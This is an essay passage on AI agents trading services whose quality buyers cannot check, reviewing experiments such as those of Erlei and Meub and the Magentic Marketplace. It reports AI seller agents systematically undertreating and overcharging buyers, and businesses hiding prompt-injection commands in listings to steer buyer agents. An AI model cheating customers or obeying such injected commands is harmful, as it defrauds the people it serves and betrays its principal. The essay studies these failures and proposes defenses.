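One result undermines the theory of equal markups. Erlei gave some Claude sellers the records of 300 human purchases and told them to maximize their own earnings. Under verifiability, these sellers charged 4 and 8 points, a markup of 2 on each service, and 67% of human buyers accepted. Claude then always provided the cheap service, although it gained nothing from this. The buyers in each group together earned almost 5 points less than they would have with human sellers.

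The theory assumes that a vendor with nothing to gain from cheating is honest. A buyer agent that can't rely on this should prefer prices that make the deep investigation more profitable for the vendor. At prices of 3 and 7, the buyer gains 2 points on average from a vendor that always searches lightly. At prices of 2 and 7, a vendor that cares about money always investigates deeply, so the buyer gains 3. That is less than the 5 points an honest vendor would provide, but it doesn't depend on the vendor's goodwill.

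### Disclosing the seller's instructions

Erlei then let human sellers decide whether to hand their pricing and service decisions to Claude. Most did, and more did when they could choose Claude's objective. The two most popular objectives were maximizing the seller's own earnings and maximizing joint earnings. About a fifth of those who delegated chose fairness.

Without any other rule, disclosing the chosen objective to buyers raised the share who bought from 66% to 80% and efficiency from 52% to 74%. The share of buyers who chose a self-interested Claude seller fell from 53% to 11%, while the share who chose one that maximized joint earnings rose from 20% to 58%.

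In other groups, where every Claude seller had to maximize its owner's earnings, disclosure left efficiency almost unchanged (52%, compared with 51%) and lowered the share of buyers who made a purchase from 70% to 56%. Disclosure therefore helped buyers find better sellers where there were any, but it didn't improve the selfish ones.

Sellers have little reason to tell buyers what objective their AI agent has. They earned the most, an average of 1.9 points, when Claude maximized their earnings and buyers didn't know it. They averaged 1.5 points when they could choose an objective and buyers could see it.

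In the experiment, buyers could trust the disclosure because Erlei controlled it. But a vendor agent's operator could publish one set of instructions and run another. An attestation from trusted hardware could rule this out if it covered the instructions as well as the program. Even an agent running the published instructions may do poor work. In the all-Claude markets with verifiability, sellers told to care only about fairness still undertreated about half of the hard cases.

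### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub repeated the one-round test with GPT-5.1 in 600 markets, 50 for each combination of rule and objective. Under liability, every buyer again entered the market. Without a rule, they bought only from the sellers that maximized joint earnings, which charged about 2 and 6 points.

Under verifiability, the GPT buyers seem to have reacted to price. Sellers without an objective charged about 4 and 7 points, with markups of 2 on the cheap service and 1 on the expensive one. Every buyer accepted, although a seller with those markups gains by always performing the cheap service. The buyer's average gain is then 5 − 4 = 1 point, less than the 1.6 from staying out. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, with equal markups, and no buyer accepted. On paper this was the better offer, worth 3 points from an honest seller. But the self-interested sellers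 would have cheated too, so refusing still saved the buyers from a loss.

In the longer version, the same eight agents traded for 16 rounds, and each saw its own past prices or choices and its earnings. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each combination of objective (one of four), verifiability (with or without), and the ability to recognize sellers from earlier rounds (with or without). They left out liability because it had already solved the problem in the one-round version.

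The table compares markets without any rule, where buyers could choose a seller but could not recognize one. The first row comes from the students.

| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Average price | Undertreatment | Buyers per active seller | Buyer earns per round | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 1.5 | 1.21 | 26% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | 4.66 | 100% | 3.0 | 1.61 | 47% |
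| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 67% | 3.95 | 100% | 3.2 | 2.50 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 4.37 | 2% | 3.9 | 5.55 | 89% |
| GPT-5.1, joint earnings | 100% | 3.43 | 6% | 3.5 | 6.23 | 87% |

The published efficiency of the human market is 13%, but its baseline includes the 1.6 points per round that student sellers earned when they had no customers. Idle GPT sellers earned nothing, so the table leaves out this income and gives 26%.

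A single sentence telling AI sellers to care about fairness or joint earnings nearly eliminated undertreatment. The other AI sellers undertreated in almost every hard case. Human sellers were in between, because some cheated and others didn't.

Fair sellers erred differently, giving the expensive service to 26% of buyers with a simple problem. The cheap service at a low price leaves the buyer with much more than the seller, and needlessly providing the expensive one narrows the gap between them. Some students had overtreated buyers at equal markups, perhaps for the same reason.

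Sellers that maximized joint earnings lost 0.82 points per round on average, and 1.06 when buyers could recognize them. No operator could sustain these losses, which arose because the sellers charged about 3.4 points for work that costs 4 on average when half the problems are hard. Under verifiability the same sellers made a profit of about 0.3 points per round, so prosocial instructions are at least compatible with a sustainable business. But the buyers' high earnings in the last row of the table depend partly on sellers taking losses.

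### Watching the price and missing the markup

In the markets with self-interested sellers, almost no buyers traded at first. Prices then fell, and from the fourth round on nearly every buyer traded, even though the sellers continued to undertreat them.

Buyers could have recognized these sellers by their prices. Among the sellers that buyers chose, those maximizing their own earnings charged an average of 3.9 points for the expensive service, and those with no objective charged 5.1. The service costs the seller 6 points to perform, so a profit-seeking seller would lose money by performing it at either price, and buyers could have expected it not to.

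If a vendor isn't liable and charges less for a deep investigation than the investigation costs, a buyer agent should treat the offer as one for a light search and either pay no more than 3 points or look elsewhere. To apply this rule to real research, the buyer has to estimate the vendor's cost from model prices, data fees and the amount of reading involved. Even a rough estimate would show that $2 is too little for a job that needs $10 of computation.

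The students made a similar mistake, since the expensive service cost an average of 5.73 points at the sellers they chose. Ignoring markups is therefore not unique to language models, and it may be easier to correct in software. Erlei and Meub cite auction experiments in which models performed very differently when given a suitable way to approach the problem. An operator could also have ordinary code calculate the markups before passing the offers to the model.

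The focus on price also concentrated trade. A GPT seller that had any customers served about three of the four buyers, twice as many as a student seller. The four buyers were copies of one model, saw the same price lists, and tended to choose the same seller.

### Did reputation hurt the buyers?

Erlei and Meub report that letting buyers recognize sellers had opposite effects in different markets. When sellers were self-interested and there was no rule, it cut the four buyers' combined income over 16 rounds from 160 points to 55, less than the 102 they would have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers had no objective, it raised buyers' income from 103 to 184.

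The first result is odd, because self-interested sellers undertreated every hard case whether or not buyers could recognize them, and charged nearly the same prices either way. With price and service unchanged, buyers' income could fall that far only if more of them had hard problems. The published earnings, prices and undertreatment rates imply the share of hard cases among buyers who traded. That share should be close to half, but it varied widely.

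| Seller's objective | Rule | Buyers' income without and with reputation | Implied share of hard cases | Gain per purchase if half were hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own earnings | None | 160 and 55 | 31% and 52% | 1.05 and 0.89 |
| No objective | None | 103 and 184 | 37% and 27% | 0.35 and 1.04 |
| Own earnings | Verifiability | 123 and 147 | 55% and 49% | 2.48 and 2.14 |
| No objective | Verifiability | 85 and 186 | 60% and 42% | 2.31 and 2.14 |

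The last two columns are calculations that Erlei and Meub do not report. These columns suggest that reputation made little difference to buyers who faced self-interested sellers. It helped somewhat with sellers that had no objective and no rule, whose undertreatment rate fell from 100% to 87%. Fifteen markets with four buyers each and 16 rounds contain 960 cases, and independent draws would almost never fall so far from one half. The markets within a condition may have shared some cases.

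The same correction also changes Erlei and Meub's conclusion that GPT markets were generally more efficient than human ones. If half the cases were hard, the figures in the first table would fall from 50% to about 21% for markets with selfish sellers and from 47% to about 25% for markets whose sellers had no objective. Neither is better than the students' result.

Erlei and Meub also concluded that verifiability offered agents little and often lowered total income. But when half the cases were hard, verifiability would have more than doubled a buyer's gain per purchase in all four comparisons. Sellers still undertreated almost every hard case, but they could no longer charge for work they had not done, and the price fell below 3 points. That price is close to what theory predicts for a market without any rule, where buyers expect a light search and pay for one.

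In all four no-rule markets, the corrected gain is below the 1.6 points buyers would earn by staying out. Buyers saw their earnings after every round and still didn't leave.

### What the simulations leave out

The sellers' behavior depended on artificial instructions. Few operators would tell an agent that its only objective is to maximize its earnings, and a real vendor agent has pages of other instructions. But GPT sellers given no objective cheated almost as often. Their instructions may have encouraged this by calling the two sides Player A and Player B and telling each agent to find a strategy for the game. A model given the names of a real customer and a real foundry might behave differently.

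In Erlei's markets with human buyers, Claude was told that real people would gain or lose money through its choices, and it still undertreated every hard case when it wasn't liable. But it was also told to maximize its owner's earnings, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have treated real customers by default.

In each all-AI market, the same model ran both the buyers and the sellers. Real buyers will use several models, which might spread trade among more vendors. This effect may be small if most buyers use a few leading models that all favor low prices.

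Both models are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years behind the current models, and GPT-5.1 is one year behind. The results of the two experiments already differ, since Claude buyers avoided every seller that wasn't liable and GPT buyers accepted some. Newer models may compare markups correctly, and newer vendor agents may cheat less or hide their cheating better. Nobody seems to have repeated the game with the models of late 2026, although it would be cheap to run.

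The simulations differ from research purchases in two other ways, one that favors the simulated buyers and one that favors real ones. Buyers in the simulations learned after every round whether the seller had solved their problem, and they still failed to punish undertreatment. A manufacturer that rarely learns whether a solvency assessment was sound would have even less to act on. On the other hand, the simulated buyers chose from a price list and had no tools. A real buyer agent can also read a log, trace a quotation, ask about a pledged machine or buy a second opinion, and software has its clearest advantage in these checks.

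### How agents buy in other markets

Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace in which agents could also ask questions (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Magentic Marketplace*). Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. An order satisfied the customer only if it included every item and feature requested, such as outdoor seating. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

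Asking questions helped the agents. Most of the commercial models did better than a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu, because the rule ignored features the menu didn't show. When the marketplace gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but doing so didn't increase customers' gain.

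The order of offers mattered even more. Bansal and colleagues found that every model strongly favored the first proposal it received, so responding fast helped a vendor 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. When the work is research, this bias would favor a vendor agent that sends a standard offer within a second over one that reads the foundry's accounts before quoting a price. A buyer agent can avoid the bias by collecting offers until a deadline and then comparing them in random order. The marketplace could also enforce this rule.

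Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate the customer's agent. Some businesses advertised invented awards or tens of thousands of satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at their rivals. The most aggressive hid commands in their descriptions that told the agent to choose them, a technique called *prompt injection*. They found vulnerabilities across models. A solvency report has far more room for hidden commands than a restaurant description, and a vendor could use them to tell the buyer agent to skip its checks. The agent that reads the report should therefore not be able to release the payment. It could instead fill in a fixed form, and separate software could use the form to decide whether to pay.

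A report can influence its reader without containing hidden commands. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Aiello, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on language tasks and showed each one the answer and explanation of a model that disagreed with it. The models often abandoned their own answers. Neither a model's size nor its confidence reliably predicted how easily it changed its answer, and small models could change the answers of much larger ones.

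That experiment used short tasks with no money at stake, but a vendor's report is also an answer with an explanation. A buyer agent could record its own estimate of the foundry's risk before it reads the report. If the estimate then falls from 30% to 5%, the agent should be able to name the document that justifies the change. Using a stronger model as the buyer agent may not be enough protection, since Aiello found that the outcome depended on the particular pair of models.

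*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o buy and sell products whose quality the buyer learned after the purchase. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they passed off poor products as good ones. In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer could pay a fixed fee to challenge the claim and receive the deposit if the claim was false. Sellers deceived buyers less under this rule. The rule relies on the buyer learning the true quality, so when the product is research, it suits only promises that the buyer can check.

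### Better models and invisible losses

Two Anthropic experiments used real goods and real owners. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy. Their agents then bargained without human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and others used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it received $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

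People hardly noticed, rating Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The sample is small and everyone worked at the same company. But these people could see both the goods and the prices, and a manufacturer would find it even harder to notice that its buyer agent had paid too much for a solvency report.

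Telling agents to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books that employees from six offices wanted to give away. It reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

This seems to contradict the credence-goods experiments, in which one sentence cut undertreatment from nearly 100% to 2%, but the instructions were of different kinds. That sentence changed whose earnings the GPT sellers tried to increase, while the employees in Project Deal asked for a particular tone of bargaining. A principal would probably gain little by telling its buyer agent to be tough, but might gain more by telling it what a missed loan would cost.

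In Project Swap, the agents traded well with what they knew, but fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Similarly, a buyer agent that doesn't know the manufacturer already holds a bank guarantee could buy a careful investigation of a risk the manufacturer no longer bears.

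### What agent buyers could improve

Economists who expect agents to improve markets mostly point to lower transaction costs. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents reduce the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Lower costs could make it worthwhile to buy pieces of research too small to justify an hour of a purchasing manager's time.

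David Rothschild and colleagues, whose work Bansal and colleagues build on, expect the greatest change when both buyers and sellers use agents. A buyer's agent could then ask about options that no catalogue lists. The foundry's agent, for example, could ask each vendor which registers it searches, whether it traces loans to related companies, and what it would charge to add a missing search. A person would rarely ask ten vendors these questions before buying a $10 report.

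Erlei and Meub point out that language models also bring wide professional expertise, which could narrow the knowledge gap between buyer and seller. Erlei cites a laboratory study of people by Tim Schneider and colleagues in which better-informed consumers raised overall welfare, but those at high risk of a serious problem lost money. When agents buy research, the buyers with the most complicated cases may likewise gain least from their agents' general knowledge.

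An AI buyer's consistency in checking work may be worth more than its expertise. A buyer has to keep checking vendors even after fifty honest deliveries, when each check looks like a waste of money, and a human manager under pressure will start to skip checks. Software can follow a fixed rule, such as checking a random 80% of deliveries, and trusted hardware could prove to vendors that the rule is in force. In the standard example, a vendor that is sure of the rule gains nothing by skimping in the hope that the buyer has become careless.

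A manufacturer's agent could also record the result of every check and pool these records with other buyers. The GPT buyers made poor use of complete records of their own trades, so the operator should decide in advance how the agent will respond to the results. One possible rule is to drop a vendor after it misses two known facts in ten orders.

### What they could make worse

When buyer agents can easily request many quotes, this can weaken vendors' incentive to diagnose a problem properly. Suppose a vendor spends half a point reading enough of the foundry's file to quote a price. If each buyer agent asks ten vendors for a quote and buys from one, the average vendor spends 5 points on diagnoses for every order it wins, while its usual profit is 1 point. It will have to charge for quotes, raise its prices or quote without reading the file. Shahidi and colleagues list this kind of congestion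 among the new problems that agents could create, along with prices that sellers deliberately make hard to compare. They consider the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

A buyer agent could limit the damage by asking three vendors instead of ten, or by paying a small fee for each diagnosis. Another reason to keep the list short is that the models in Magentic Marketplace chose better from three options than from a hundred.

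Price competition is more dangerous when buyers can't see quality. If most buyer agents choose the lowest price, a vendor that charges 7 points for a deep investigation loses orders to one that charges 4 for a light search. The careful vendor can compete by offering better evidence of its work, but only if buyer agents consider that evidence. Otherwise it has to do less thorough work or leave the market. A principal that judges its agent by how much money the agent saves would then see the falling prices as a success.

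A vendor that serves three quarters of the market has more future business to lose than a small one, so even a low chance of exposure can keep it honest if buyers share what they find. But its mistakes would also affect more buyers. If it assesses the foundry for all of the foundry's customers and overlooks the loan, they may all prepay in the same month.

Buyer and seller agents could share blind spots, since models from different developers often make the same errors. In the one-model markets, the buyers showed this problem by all preferring the same price list. In research, the vendor, the buyer agent and the evaluator could all be misled by the same note in the accounts. Human buyers are less consistent, so some are easy to fool, but there is a better chance that one of them notices the problem.

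As buyer agents become more capable, what they buy may also change. A manufacturer will have less reason to order work that its own agent could do and therefore judge. It will still order investigations that need private data, special access or unusual skill, and these are the hardest to check. The average purchase could become more of a credence good even as every buyer agent gets better at checking.

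The principal also has trouble verifying the buyer agent's work. The manufacturer usually can't tell whether its agent chose the right vendor, paid a fair price or read the report closely, and the employees in Project Deal couldn't tell either. No instruction can anticipate every case, so the agent has to fill in what the principal left out. If the agent belongs to a marketplace or earns commissions from vendors, its operator may also profit from steering orders, much as the Indian insurance agents did.

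A principal can test its buyer agent with planted offers, much as a tester would check a vendor. It could add an invented vendor that offers a deep investigation for less than the computation would cost, and see whether the agent buys it. It could also send the agent a polished report that omits a pledged machine listed in the manufacturer's files, and see whether the agent notices. These tests cost little, and the principal knows the right answer to each, which it rarely does for real orders.
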